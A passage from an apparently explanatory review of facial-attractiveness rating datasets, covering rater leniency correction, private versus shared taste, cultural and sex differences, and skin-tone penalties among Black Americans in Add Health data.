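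Little is known about who applied the original tags. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists "attractive" among the highly subjective tags and attributes all the tags to a "professional labeling company". *Fairness GAN* (2018) cites a fuller description, in which the labelers were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), Park and He say the documentation gives limited information about who assigned the dataset's "male" tag and how ambiguous cases were resolved. The information is just as limited for "attractive". Without the number of judgments per photograph, nobody can calculate the tag's reliability or tell whether a yes reflects a majority or one person's opinion.

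The tag seems to record different standards for women and men. Park and He sorted the other 39 tags into bundles that tend to occur together. One bundle combines youth with make-up and lipstick, while another combines signs of ageing, facial hair and body size with neckties. Women received the "attractive" tag more often overall, but their odds of receiving it dropped much more than men's between the youthful bundle and the ageing one. The overall rates alone would have made the annotators seem kinder to women.

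An earlier study, *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), found no clear link between "attractive" and the other tags. It used a map of which tags occur together and a small decision tree, whereas Park and He analysed all 202,599 images and let the associations differ by sex. Park and He's evidence is stronger, though it can't show whether the annotators were reacting to age itself or to something else in the photographs.

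Combining raters' judgements into scores can change the target again. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues, 2020) examined a dataset of short videos in which annotators had compared pairs of people on personality traits. The dataset's creators had turned these choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model. In pairs of a man and a woman, the annotators' choices favoured women overall, and the scores favoured women more strongly than the choices did for every trait.

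This may be partly because a ranking turns a slight preference into a fixed order. Suppose annotators choose the woman in 55% of comparisons between a woman and a man, and the people in the videos don't otherwise differ. With enough comparisons, the model gives every woman a slightly higher score than every man. Ranking people by score then puts the woman first in 100% of these pairs.

### The 2026 release of MEBeauty

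MEBeauty is the best documented of the five datasets for studying individual raters. Lebedeva, Guo and Ying published the original in 2022. Lebedeva's 2026 re-release removes duplicates and unusable files, rebuilds the training and test sets, and includes every individual score, but adds no new ratings. It has 68,868 attractiveness ratings from 593 people, whereas Li and colleagues' table of datasets lists only 300 raters for MEBeauty.

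In a second set of 72,531 ratings, 631 people said whether they would date the person shown. A straight woman may find another woman very attractive but not want to date her. The average answer therefore depends on how many raters are attracted to the sex of the person shown, as well as on that person's looks. This question might suit a dating app better, but a model trained on the answers would not be an attractiveness scorer.

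The release includes 860 different raters across both questions, so 364 people must have answered both. The two averages for a face therefore come from partly different groups of people. The individual scores allow a better comparison, using only people who gave the same face both ratings.

The main change is that the new label removes each rater's leniency before averaging, because a different group of raters scored each face. The new label still uses all the raters, and it differs from the plain mean by up to 1.2 points for a single face on a scale from 1 to 10.

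A small example shows how such a correction can work. Ana rates faces P and R, and Ben rates Q and R.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's score | 6 | – | 6 |
| Ben's score | – | 5 | 4 |
| Plain mean | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Corrected mean | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Ana scored R, the only face they both rated, 2 points higher than Ben did. If that gap is due to leniency, Ana's scores run 1 point above the pair's average and Ben's run 1 point below it. Subtracting 1 from Ana's scores and adding 1 to Ben's gives P a label of 5 and Q a label of 6, whereas the plain means ranked P above Q.

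Simply subtracting each rater's average score would be less accurate. Ana's average is 6 and Ben's is 4.5, a gap of only 1.5, because Ben also saw Q, the most attractive face. A standard solution is to estimate the faces and the raters together. Using the earlier decomposition of a rating, with $m$ for the overall level, $f_j$ for the face and $\ell_i$ for the rater's leniency, one finds the values that minimise

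$$\sum_{i,j} (r_{ij} - m - f_j - \ell_i)^2$$

over all the ratings that exist, with the leniencies averaging zero. The corrected label is $m + f_j$. In the example, this gives exactly the values in the table.

The example also assumes that Ana is generous, which can't be tested with only two raters. Ana may just happen to like R, in which case lowering Ana's score for P is a mistake. With more shared faces, individual preferences like this tend to cancel out. MEBeauty's raters scored about 116 faces each on average, enough for a reasonable estimate of most people's leniency. AHEAD's raters scored only ten each, so estimates of their leniency would be much rougher, and AHEAD's use of the median doesn't correct for leniency. SCUT-FBP5500 doesn't need the correction for ranking faces within each of its four sets, because all 60 volunteers scored every face.

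The correction moves all of a rater's scores by the same amount, so it can't change the gap between any two of them. Suppose a strict rater gives a light-skinned face 7 and an equally attractive dark-skinned face 5. Adding 1 point for strictness makes the scores 8 and 6, and the 2-point penalty for darker skin remains. The correction may make the penalty easier for a model to learn, by removing random variation that partly hid it.

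Correcting for leniency also leaves private taste in the ratings, along with differences in how much of the scale people use. The correction can't show whether the raters as a group were harsh, because it measures each rater's leniency relative to the other raters.

The plain mean averages the scores from the people who saw a face, while the corrected mean estimates what that average would have been if everyone in the pool had rated it. The release also includes a histogram of the scores for each face, which some training methods use in place of a single label. The histogram uses uncorrected scores, so a model trained on it learns to predict the ratings of the people who saw each face, including the effect of their leniency.

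Most of MEBeauty's raters have no recorded gender, ethnicity or age. For most of the ratings, researchers therefore can't test whether people favour their own ethnic group, whether men and women differ, or whether older raters give older faces higher scores. The raters who do have recorded demographics may not be typical of the others. Researchers also can't reweight the whole pool to match a country's population, as pollsters often do with unrepresentative samples. The raters may be diverse, as the release states, but users can't check how diverse they are.

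Identifying groups of raters with similar tastes from the ratings alone is also difficult. If two people each score a random 116 of the roughly 2,500 faces, they will have only five or six in common on average. That is too few to tell whether their tastes agree, so finding groups would require pooling weak evidence from many pairs of raters.

### What the quality checks can detect

Xie and colleagues tested their labels by repeatedly splitting the raters into two groups, whose mean scores correlated at 0.966 to 0.973. With about 35 raters in each group, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a correlation of roughly 0.45 to 0.51 between two individual raters. They also asked 20 people to rate the faces again one and two weeks later, and each person's scores correlated with their earlier ones at 0.727 on average. Dividing the correlation between individuals by 0.727 suggests, very roughly, that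 60 to 70% of the raters' stable taste was shared and the rest was private. The extra beautiful faces probably raise the shared part.

Liang and colleagues checked their volunteers for carelessness by showing about 10% of the faces twice and asking for another rating when a volunteer's scores were inconsistent. They also compared each score with the face's mean score from all 60 volunteers. They treated scores more than 2 points from the mean as outliers, found that fewer than 0.5% qualified, and took this as a sign of reliability. But on a scale from 1 to 5, this check can't detect disagreement about a face with a mean of 3. Even if the volunteers disagreed as much as possible, with 30 giving the face 1 and 30 giving it 5, every score would be exactly 2 points from the mean and none would count as an outlier.

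Li and colleagues went further and planned to reject any rater whose scores had a rank correlation below 0.75 or too many outliers. All 20 raters passed, but the rule could have excluded people with unusual tastes as well as careless raters, making the sample less representative of the platform's customers. Gulati and colleagues avoided this problem by instead using four attention checks and replacing the 17 people who failed at least two.

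### What the makers say a model learns

The older papers describe their labels almost as facts. Xie and colleagues cite research describing beauty as a universal concept that machines can learn, though they also call it "subjective to some extent". Liang and colleagues call the mean score the "ground-truth" but admit that beauty is hard to define in absolute terms.

Lebedeva's release of MEBeauty makes the narrower claim that a model trained on it "learns only the preferences of these raters", including their possible biases, and predicts their ratings rather than any property of the people shown. According to the release, the scores don't measure anyone's value, and users should not draw conclusions from them about any gender, ethnicity or age group. The terms allow only non-commercial academic research on facial attractiveness. The narrower claim describes the data more accurately, although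 a model trained on the default label learns only the average of the raters' preferences.

Gulati and colleagues acknowledge their raters' lack of diversity, but point to an earlier study across 45 countries in which people everywhere tended to credit attractive faces with other good qualities. That study supports their conclusion about this tendency, the halo effect, which they were studying. It doesn't support using their labels to score faces on behalf of people elsewhere, because people in two countries could both think that beautiful people are trustworthy and still disagree about who is beautiful.

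## How far raters agree and where groups differ

Most attractiveness datasets contain one rating per person and face, so they can't separate private taste from noise. Some experiments can, because each person rates the same faces twice. If someone dislikes a face both times, the dislike counts as private taste; otherwise it counts as noise.

### The beholder index

Honekopp used repeat ratings to calculate a beholder index, which is private taste as a share of all stable taste. Let $\sigma_f^2$ be the variance of shared taste, $\sigma_t^2$ the variance of private taste and $\sigma_\ell^2$ the variance of leniency. The index has two versions:

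$$b_1 = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_f^2} \qquad\qquad b_2 = \frac{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_\ell^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_\ell^2 + \sigma_f^2}$$

The index $b$ measures how much of raters' stable taste is private, from 0 (all of it is shared) to 1 (raters have no taste in common). One version, $b_1$, treats a rater's leniency as a habit of using the scale. The other, $b_2$, counts leniency as taste, because someone who gives nearly everyone a low score may really find few people attractive. $b_1$ is the relevant version for ranking faces, but $b_2$ also matters for a system with a fixed cut-off.

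For *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, 95 heterosexual women, most of them psychology students in Vienna, rated 100 photographs of white men from 1 to 7. They first looked through all the faces to get a sense of the range, and they rated them again a week later. About half of the women rated by their own taste. In their scores, shared taste had a variance of 1.179, private taste 0.677, leniency 0.260 and noise 0.480. So $b_1$ was 0.677/(0.677 + 1.179), or 0.36, and $b_2$ was 0.44. The researchers gave no margins of error because the usual ones are misleading for variance estimates, so small differences between studies may mean little.

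Kramer and colleagues had ten students rate 200 photographs of white celebrities for attractiveness, twice in one sitting. Half of the celebrities were famous only in their own countries, and the students recognised none of this half. For these unfamiliar faces, $b_1$ was 0.31. Other groups of ten students rated the same photographs for other traits. Attractiveness was much closer to age ($b_1$ = 0.18), where raters estimate a fact, than to resemblance to the rater's own mother or father ($b_1$ = 0.82), where raters have no reason to agree.

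Honekopp's original figures were higher. According to Kramer and colleagues, $b_1$ was 0.49 in the first of the three experiments, which fits Honekopp's conclusion that private taste is "about as powerful as shared taste". *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* summarises the same work as percentages of all variation, with about 33% for shared taste and 26% for private taste, or 45% if private taste includes leniency. The rest is noise, so to compare these percentages with the index, private taste has to be divided by the sum of private and shared taste. This gives 26/59, or 0.44, without leniency and 45/78, or 0.58, with it.

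Honekopp's work can therefore support either "about half" or "almost 60%", depending mainly on whether leniency counts as taste. The summary in percentages doesn't specify which of the three experiments it describes, which may be why it implies a $b_1$ of 0.44 rather than 0.49.

| Experiment | Faces | Second rating | $b_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honekopp, first experiment | People aged 16 to 37 | A week later | 0.49 |
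| *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* | 100 white men of about the raters' age | A week later | 0.36 |
| Kramer and colleagues, unfamiliar faces | 100 white men and women aged about 20 to 70 | Same sitting | 0.31 |
| Kramer and colleagues, familiar faces | White celebrities whom all ten raters recognised | Same sitting | 0.42 |

An index of 0.5 doesn't mean that two people disagree about every second pair of faces, which is how often they would disagree if they chose by coin toss. If tastes follow a normal distribution, two people whose stable tastes correlate at $\rho$ put two randomly chosen faces in the same order with probability

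$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

Here $\rho$ is $1 - b_1$. Two people agree about two-thirds of pairs when $b_1$ is 0.5, and about 72% when it is 0.36. The population's average matches one person's order a little more often, for 75% of pairs in the first case and 80% in the second, because its correlation with that person's taste is $\sqrt{\rho}$.

Even a face-scoring model that predicted average ratings perfectly would therefore choose the face a typical user finds less attractive in a fifth to a quarter of comparisons. These mistakes would be most common between faces with similar average ratings, such as the finalists of a contest.

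### What changes the measured agreement

The beholder index depends on the faces as much as on the raters. If the Vienna researchers had chosen men who looked more alike, and this had halved the variance of shared taste but left private taste the same, $b_1$ would have risen from 0.36 to 0.53 without any rater changing their mind about anyone. Honekopp had warned that a uniform set of faces can inflate estimates of private taste, so the Vienna team ran a preliminary test and took half of its photographs from above the median and half from below.

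Kramer and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their own low figure. Their faces spanned about fifty years of age, while Honekopp's spanned only about twenty, and students tend to agree that older faces are less attractive. The index was low even though the students had only a short break between the two rounds. They may have remembered some of their first scores, which would have raised the index by making chance reactions look like stable taste.

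Judgments of trustworthiness suggest how much the choice of photographs might affect agreement. In Kramer and colleagues' experiment, where some people smiled and others didn't, 59% of the stable variation in judgments of unfamiliar faces was shared. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method* describes an experiment with 120 faces, all with neutral expressions, in which shared variation was under 4% of the total and private variation was at least about 20%. That implies that more than 80% of the stable variation was private, compared with 41% in Kramer and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments also had different raters, but most people see a face as more trustworthy when it smiles, so using only neutral faces probably removes much of the agreement.

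High agreement among a dataset's raters doesn't guarantee that a model trained on it will serve its users well. SCUT-FBP5500 contains photos of people aged 15 to 60, and its raters may agree partly because they share preferences about age. If so, they would agree less about people of similar ages. A model could then score well on the whole dataset and still poorly predict the choices of a dating app user who mostly sees people in their twenties.

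The wording of the question had little effect on how the men ranked, but it did change their scores. The other half of the women in Vienna rated how attractive people in general would find each man. Their average scores correlated at 0.98 with those of the women who gave their own taste, but the overall mean was higher (3.79 compared with 2.97). A developer who only ranks faces could therefore use either question, but one who discards faces below a fixed score would keep many more by asking about people in general. Telling the women to ignore their own taste reduced $b_1$ to 0.27. About a quarter of the stable variation was therefore still private, so the women also had different ideas of what other people like.

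The same women rated abstract paintings, for which $b_1$ was 0.74. It fell only to 0.68 when they tried to predict other people's taste, and the two groups' averages correlated at 0.64. Averaging therefore suits faces better than abstract art, and a developer can't assume that a rule that works tolerably for faces will work for images in general.

### Averages and individuals

About half of the meaningful variation in attractiveness ratings is individual, according to Honekopp and an earlier study, both cited in Rigotti's thesis *Beholding Beauty* (2014). The thesis also says, however, that the great majority of researchers believe standards of beauty are widely shared, even across cultures. For this view it cites a 2000 meta-analysis by Judith Langlois and colleagues, which is the usual reference.

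These claims are compatible if one is about average ratings and the other about individual raters. In the Vienna experiment, Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of the reliability of the mean, was above 0.98, while the ratings of two individuals correlated at just 0.48 to 0.58. Kramer and colleagues found an alpha of 0.93 with only ten raters.

Other measures fall between alpha and the correlation between two raters. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024) recalculated results from an earlier study that compared each rater's scores with the average of everyone else's. The mean correlation was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes and 0.31 for artworks. If the group is large, squaring this correlation gives roughly the correlation between two individuals, which would be about 0.72 for faces, still higher than in Vienna,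 and about 0.10 for artworks.

Evidence from infants also suggests that some taste is shared. Rigotti cites experiments in which babies as young as 14 hours old preferred to look at faces that adults had rated as attractive. Newborns are very unlikely to have learned this preference from the media. But a tendency to look longer at some faces doesn't provide a full ranking or an estimate of how much adults' tastes differ.

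Averages can also make two cultures look more alike than their members are. Leaving leniency aside, suppose that the variation in one person's ratings has these sources:

- 30% is taste that people in two countries share
- 5% is taste particular to the person's own country
- 25% is private taste
- 40% is noise

In this example, ratings by two people from the same country would correlate at 0.35, and ratings by two people from different countries at 0.30. The average ratings of two large national samples would correlate at 0.30/0.35, or 0.86, because averaging removes private taste and noise. This high correlation shows that the countries have similar standards, but it does not measure private taste, which is five times as large as the national difference.

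Men and women can give very similar average ratings to women's bodies. For *The relationship of female physical attractiveness to body fatness*, men and women in several countries rated 21 images of women. Within each country, the men's average ratings accounted for between 94% and 99% of the variation in the women's. After correction for multiple comparisons, men's and women's scores did not differ significantly for any image. A developer who wanted only the average ranking of those 21 images would get nearly the same result from raters of either sex. These averages don't show how much individual men disagreed with one another.

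### Where private taste comes from

Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues investigated the origin of private taste in 2015. Their paper's title states the main result: *Individual Aesthetic Preferences for Faces Are Shaped Mostly by Environments, Not Genes* (Medical Xpress, *Is beauty really in the 'eye of the beholder'?*, 2015). More than 35,000 people visited the team's online test, according to Medical News Today. The researchers estimated that one person's preferences agree about 50% with another's, which is close to Honekopp's result.

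They then compared twins. Identical twins have the same genes, fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, and both kinds usually grow up together. If genes shaped private taste, identical twins would agree more closely than fraternal twins, and if upbringing shaped it, both kinds would agree more closely than strangers. Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports that even identical twins disagreed, and that most differences in taste came from experiences unique to each person. In Psychologie Aktuell's *Is beauty really in the eye of the beholder?*, Germine mentions friends, peers and the media as possible influences, and says the environments that matter are not the ones siblings share.

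Twin studies attribute differences in taste to individual experience when genes and shared upbringing don't explain them. Careless ratings can be counted among those differences unless the researchers correct for them. The method also can't explain shared taste. If everyone in a country prefers a certain nose, twins agree about it no more than strangers do, so comparing them can't show whether the preference is inherited or comes from advertisements they have all seen.

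An earlier study by Bronstad and Russell seems to point the other way. It found that people agreed more with family and friends than with others, according to Mind Hacks' *Social influences on the beautiful face* (2008). Both results can be true, since friends and partners may choose each other partly for their similar tastes, or may come to share them later. A dataset rated by acquaintances can therefore show more agreement than exists among the public. The German raters in the study by Danner and colleagues were students and their relatives, which may have increased their apparent agreement.

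If private taste comes mainly from individual experience, a developer can't infer much of it from a user's age, country or family background. The developer would need ratings or choices from that user to predict what they like.

### Differences between cultures

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived*, studied individual and cultural differences in one experiment with 80 young heterosexual men. Forty were white Western Europeans with minimal experience of other cultures, and 40 were Chinese men who had been in the United Kingdom for less than six months. Each man used a 1-to-9 scale to rate 1,950 computer-generated faces of 25-year-old women. In each group, 20 men saw faces of their own ethnicity and 20 saw faces of the other group's.

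The computer varied the shape and colouring of the faces at random. For each man, the researchers calculated how each feature changed as his ratings rose. If the faces he rated highly tended to have pointed chins, the model of his taste included a pointed chin. Researchers using this technique, called reverse correlation, don't have to guess beforehand which features matter or ask raters to explain their choices.

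Men in both groups preferred smaller faces than average, with prominent foreheads and dark eyelids. Western European men also liked pouting mouths and darker, redder skin, while East Asian men liked high nose bridges, pointed chins and lighter skin. Contrary to two popular evolutionary theories, neither group preferred the average face or one that exaggerated the features that distinguish women from men.

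The four groups' average preferences explained about as much of the variation as individual men's departures from those averages. This probably overstates the difference between cultures. The researchers measured each preference from zero, meaning no preference, so the groups' share includes preferences common to both cultures, such as the one for smaller faces. Differences between the cultures must explain less than that share, and so probably explained less than individual taste. On the other hand, all the images were of hairless heads of 25-year-old women, and such a uniform set leaves less room for shared taste. Forty men per culture are also too few to represent Europe or East Asia.

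Even a modest cultural difference can affect a label, because it doesn't average out within a group as individual tastes do. If a rater pool had equal numbers of these Western European and East Asian men, their opposite preferences about skin would partly cancel, and the labels would mostly reflect the size of the face and forehead. If 90% of the pool came from one group, the labels would also reflect that group's preference about skin.

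Raters also apply their own culture's standards to faces of other ethnicities. The Western Europeans liked darker, redder skin on East Asian faces as much as on Western ones. The East Asians liked high nose bridges and pointed chins on Western faces too, although their preference for lighter skin was weaker there. Both groups also had some preferences specific to faces of the other ethnicity. Young Asian adults rated the Caucasian faces in SCUT-FBP5500, so those labels probably combine the raters' general taste with preferences specific to Caucasian faces.

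Those labels may also be less stable. *Let's put a smile on that face* cites cross-cultural research in which raters agreed more about faces of their own ethnicity than about others. Raters from a single ethnic group would then give noisier labels to faces from other groups, and a model might predict those labels less accurately even if the raters had no overall preference for their own group.

Cultures can also differ in how they use the scale. In two web experiments with Japanese and American raters, *Cultural and Gender Influences on Facial Attractiveness* (2025) found positive correlations between ratings across culture, age and sex, though the facial features associated with high scores differed. Japanese raters gave fairly moderate scores, while Americans used more of the range. If a developer averages such ratings together, the Americans have more influence on how the faces rank, even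 after a correction for leniency.

### Women, men and age

The largest analysis of attractiveness ratings so far, published by Eugen Wassiliwizky and colleagues in 2026, found that women's faces received higher average scores than men's across cultures and age groups. It covered 52 studies with about 28,500 raters from 76 countries, 17,000 photographs and 1.5 million ratings (Petrova, 2026, *Both men and women rate female faces as more attractive*). The original studies had not set out to compare the sexes (Smithsonian Magazine, *People Across Cultures Find Women's Faces to Be More Attractive Than Men's*), so their raters had little reason to guess that anyone would look for this gap.

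The average gap between ratings of women's and men's faces is small compared with the variation within each sex. According to NDTV's *Women’s faces rated more attractive than men’s across cultures, sexes, and ages*, the average woman's face scored higher than nearly 60% of men's faces. If there were no gap, the figure would be 50%. Assuming scores follow a normal distribution, the gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the sex of the person shown accounts for less than 2% of the variation between faces.

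However, a small gap between groups has a larger effect when only the top scorers are selected. If equal numbers of men and women entered a contest and a model reproduced this gap exactly, women would make up about 61% of the top tenth. A developer could avoid this by ranking each sex separately, as Beauty.AI did.

That calculation may overstate women's advantage at the very top. In a follow-up article, Wassiliwizky reports that scores for women's faces are spread roughly symmetrically around their mean, while scores for men's faces include an unusually large group of very high ones (summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *The Perception of Male Beauty*, 2026). A model trained only on each sex's average score would miss those men, but one trained on a label for each face could still learn to recognise them.

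The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Women's Faces Are Rated More Attractive than Men's Worldwide* (2026) reports that the gap between the scores of women's and men's faces was larger among female raters. Both sexes gave men's faces similar, fairly low scores, but women gave women's faces much higher ones. Men also tended to rate more strictly overall, though this effect was considerably smaller than the gap and varied between cultures. Adding women to a rater pool would therefore raise the scores of women's faces relative to men's, but it wouldn't necessarily change how women's faces rank against each other.

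Part of the gap comes from face shape. Petrova reports that differences between masculine and feminine shapes explained about a third of the gap among female raters and nearly half among male raters, after the researchers controlled for youthfulness and how typical a face was. The 2025 preprint, Wassiliwizky, Zietsch and Ullen's *The Gender Attractiveness Gap*, had put the share at about two-thirds. The later figures are probably more reliable, because the preprint's estimate may include some of the effect of youthfulness and typicality.

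The pattern also had exceptions. Male raters showed no measurable gap for Black faces, and female raters' gap for those faces disappeared once the researchers controlled for shape. In six of the studies, people rated themselves, and men and women gave similar scores. A developer who raised every man's score by the same amount would therefore overcorrect for some groups and leave others with a gap.

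It is unclear what these ratings measure. Psychologists often treat them as a sign of whom people want as partners, but the gap is largest when mostly heterosexual women rate other women. Wassiliwizky argues that raters may be making a general aesthetic judgment and suggests asking more direct questions in research on sexual attraction. MEBeauty's separate question about dating is one example.

Gulati and colleagues found a similar pattern in AHEAD, their dataset of original and filtered photographs. They rescaled the answers to allow for uneven steps between points on the scale, then modelled each rating with terms for the age and sex of the rater and of the person shown. Both sexes rated women's faces higher than men's, and female raters gave women's faces higher scores than male raters did. Male and female raters gave men's faces similar scores in the original photographs, but male raters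 gave them lower scores than female raters did after the beauty filter was applied.

The rater's age had no significant effect on attractiveness scores overall, and with 2,748 raters, a large overall effect would probably have shown up. But older raters' scores fell less steeply as the apparent age of the face increased. Two pools of raters can therefore give similar average scores and still rank faces differently. SCUT-FBP5500's raters were all between 18 and 27, so its labels probably rank older faces lower than an older pool's would.

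Wassiliwizky and colleagues found that male raters became stricter relative to women as they got older. Gulati and colleagues' model didn't include an interaction between the rater's age and sex, so it could have missed this effect. Each of their raters also saw only ten faces, once each, so the study can't separate private taste from noise or compare either with the differences between groups.

Raters' sexual orientation can also matter. *New attractiveness research reveals surprising preference for femininity in men's faces* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of how culture and sexual orientation together shape preferences for masculine or feminine faces. Preferences also varied with the sex and ethnicity of the person shown, and no group showed much liking for masculine men's faces. A dataset that records only its raters' sex would not show such differences. Neither would the experiments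 in Vienna and with Zhan and colleagues' computer-generated faces, because they included only heterosexual people rating the other sex.

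## Skin tone and attractiveness ratings

Comparing groups of raters can't reveal a bias that all the groups share. To find one, researchers have to look at which people get lower scores. Their main data source is Add Health, a large social survey that has followed 20,745 American students since the 1994–95 school year. In each of four rounds of home interviews, when respondents were between 12 and 32 years old, interviewers rated their physical attractiveness from 1 (very unattractive) to 5 (very attractive).

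White respondents were rated only about 0.08 points more attractive than Black respondents. In *Leveraging Genomic Data to Document Within-Race Attractiveness Penalties Among Black Americans*, Taddess, Zhang and Trejo (2026) found much larger differences among Black respondents.

### Measuring skin tone

Comparing light-skinned and dark-skinned people of the same race requires a good measure of skin tone. Add Health's interviewers recorded it in five categories, from black to white. Each record is one interviewer's impression at one moment, and Taddess and colleagues cite research showing that such impressions vary with the rater and the context.

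Perceived skin tone can also differ from what an instrument measures. In *Simulated intra-individual skin color changes and their impact on facial attractiveness* (2025), Koizumi, Nagashima and colleagues showed people in Japan an average woman's face, and 56% said it looked bright. When the researchers made the skin redder without changing its measured lightness, the share rose to 72%. The same change made an average man's face look less bright.

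Random errors in skin-tone ratings make a penalty look smaller than it is. Let $\beta$ be the true change in attractiveness score for each step of skin tone, $\sigma_x^2$ the variance of actual skin tone, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the errors. A regression that uses the ratings will tend to find a slope of

$$\beta \cdot \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If errors make up half of the variation in the ratings, the regression estimate is only half of the actual penalty. Other errors could make the estimate too large. For example, in Add Health's third round, interviewers recorded both skin tone and attractiveness, and some may have recorded lighter skin for people they found attractive.

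Taddess and colleagues avoided both problems by using DNA. Software compared about 276,000 points in each respondent's genome with the genomes of reference groups from Sub-Saharan Africa, Europe, East Asia and the indigenous Americas, and estimated what share of the person's DNA resembled each group's. Among the 2,087 Black respondents with usable data, the average estimate was 81% Sub-Saharan African and 18% European.

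These shares correlate with skin tone, hair texture, facial structure and other visible features to which Americans attach racial meaning. Researchers can estimate them with little error, they don't change during a person's life, and no interviewer knew them. Their main drawback is that they combine many features, so a penalty linked to African genetic similarity doesn't measure colorism alone.

### Penalties among Black Americans

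Taddess and colleagues compared people of the same age rated by the same interviewer, which removes differences in interviewers' leniency. Among Black respondents, each additional 10 percentage points of African genetic similarity was associated with an attractiveness score 0.11 standard deviations lower, or about 0.09 points on the five-point scale. The chance of a "very attractive" rating was 3.5 percentage points lower, a drop of about a quarter from its usual level.

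Respondents at the 95th percentile of African genetic similarity (94%) scored about 0.52 standard deviations lower than those at the 5th percentile (46%). This difference is more than five times the average gap between Black and White respondents. But genetic similarity accounts for only about 2% of the variation in single ratings, so it is a poor predictor of any one person's score.

Poverty doesn't explain most of the penalty, which fell from 0.11 to 0.07 standard deviations after the researchers controlled for family and neighbourhood circumstances, the race interviewers assigned, and recorded skin tone, hair colour and eye colour. But interviewers also saw people's clothes and heard them speak, so their ratings don't isolate the face as ratings of photographs would.

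Among people with the same recorded skin tone, those with more African genetic similarity still received lower ratings. Taddess and colleagues conclude that hair texture and facial structure probably affect ratings too. That is plausible, but two people in the "medium brown" category can have visibly different skin tones, and the genetic measure may partly reflect that difference.

For each additional 10 percentage points of African similarity, the scores given by White interviewers fell by 0.061 standard deviations and those given by Black interviewers fell by 0.159, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The difference arose partly because Black interviewers gave more high ratings to Black respondents with low African similarity. On average, Black respondents received similar scores from Black interviewers and other interviewers.

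The penalty also varied by region: 0.145 in the South, 0.094 in the Northeast and 0.073 in the Midwest, with none detectable in the West. Taddess and colleagues analysed region and interviewer's race separately, so the two patterns may overlap if Black interviewers more often worked in the South. In their supplement, they report almost identical penalties for men and women, and for male and female interviewers.

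### Mixed-race identity and earnings

Reece (2015), in *What are You Mixed with*, used Add Health to ask whether racial identity affects attractiveness ratings apart from appearance. In the first round, the 226 Black respondents who also identified with another race averaged 3.74, compared with 3.47 for the 3,029 who identified only as Black. The mixed-race group also had lighter skin on average (3.1 compared with 2.27 on a scale where 5 is white).

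Reece then fitted an ordered logistic regression, which estimates how a characteristic changes the odds of getting a higher rating. With controls for age, gender, grooming and other circumstances, the coefficient for mixed-race identity was 0.66, or odds about 1.9 times as high. Adding skin tone, hair colour and eye colour reduced it only to 0.59, or odds about 1.8 times as high. The coefficient for each step towards lighter skin was 0.11.

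Reece takes this as evidence that being seen as "not only black" raises ratings beyond any effect of appearance, but the controls were too crude to establish that. Interviewers recorded skin tone about six years after the attractiveness ratings, and the controls included hair colour but not hair texture or face shape. Taddess and colleagues report results suggesting that these missing features matter. They also found a similar penalty for African genetic similarity among people who identified only as Black and those who also identified with another race.

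Attractiveness ratings are linked to earnings, most strongly among Black Americans. In *Beholding inequality*, Monk, Esposito and Lee (2021) combined attractiveness ratings from four rounds of Add Health and compared the earnings of people at the 5th and 95th percentiles, controlling for education, age and marital status. For every dollar earned by Black men at the 95th percentile, those at the 5th earned an estimated 61 cents. The figure was 63 cents for Black women and between 78 and 88 cents for White and Hispanic men and women. Under the same controls, Black people overall earned 87 cents for every dollar earned by White people.

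The result for Black men depended on how the researchers used the ratings. In a preliminary paper, Monk, Esposito and Lee (2017) used one interviewer's rating and reduced it to attractive or not. Black women rated attractive earned 18% more than other Black women. Black men rated attractive earned 10% more than other Black men, the same difference as among White men, but the estimate for Black men was too imprecise to rule out no difference. The later article averaged four ratings, which reduces noise and probably helped reveal the steeper relationship.

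These comparisons don't prove that employers reward looks, because people with more money can afford better clothes and dental care, which may raise their ratings. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that Kanazawa and Still found no significant link between looks and income after accounting for traits such as health, intelligence and personality. This dispute over what causes differences in pay doesn't affect the finding that interviewers gave lower scores to Black people with more African features.

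### Changing only the skin

Photo editing can show how ratings of the same person would change with lighter skin, which surveys can't. *Effects of facial skin pigmentation on social judgments in a Mexican population* (Martínez-Ramírez, Puts and colleagues, 2023) used pictures of eight European American men and eight men from the Me'Phaa, an Indigenous people of Mexico. The researchers made a light-skinned and a dark-skinned version of each face without changing its shape. Seven hundred Mexican adults, most of whom described themselves as Mestizo, each rated six pictures on a scale from 1 to 9. No one saw two versions of the same man.

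| Version of the photograph | Me'Phaa men | European American men |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.50 | 4.30 |
| Edited, dark skin | 2.94 | 3.30 |
| Edited, light skin | 3.75 | 4.77 |

The fairest comparison is between the two edited versions, because editing also smoothed spots and wrinkles. This smoothing seems to have raised the Me'Phaa men's score from 2.50 to 2.94, even though their skin stayed dark. Lighter skin added another 0.81 points for the Me'Phaa men and 1.47 for the European Americans.

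Skin colour didn't fully account for the difference between the groups. The European Americans scored about a point higher than Me'Phaa men with equally light skin, perhaps because their faces were shaped differently or two laboratories had taken the photographs with different cameras. But the Me'Phaa men with light skin scored higher than the European Americans with dark skin. The researchers found no clear sign that ratings depended on the raters' own ethnicity or skin colour.

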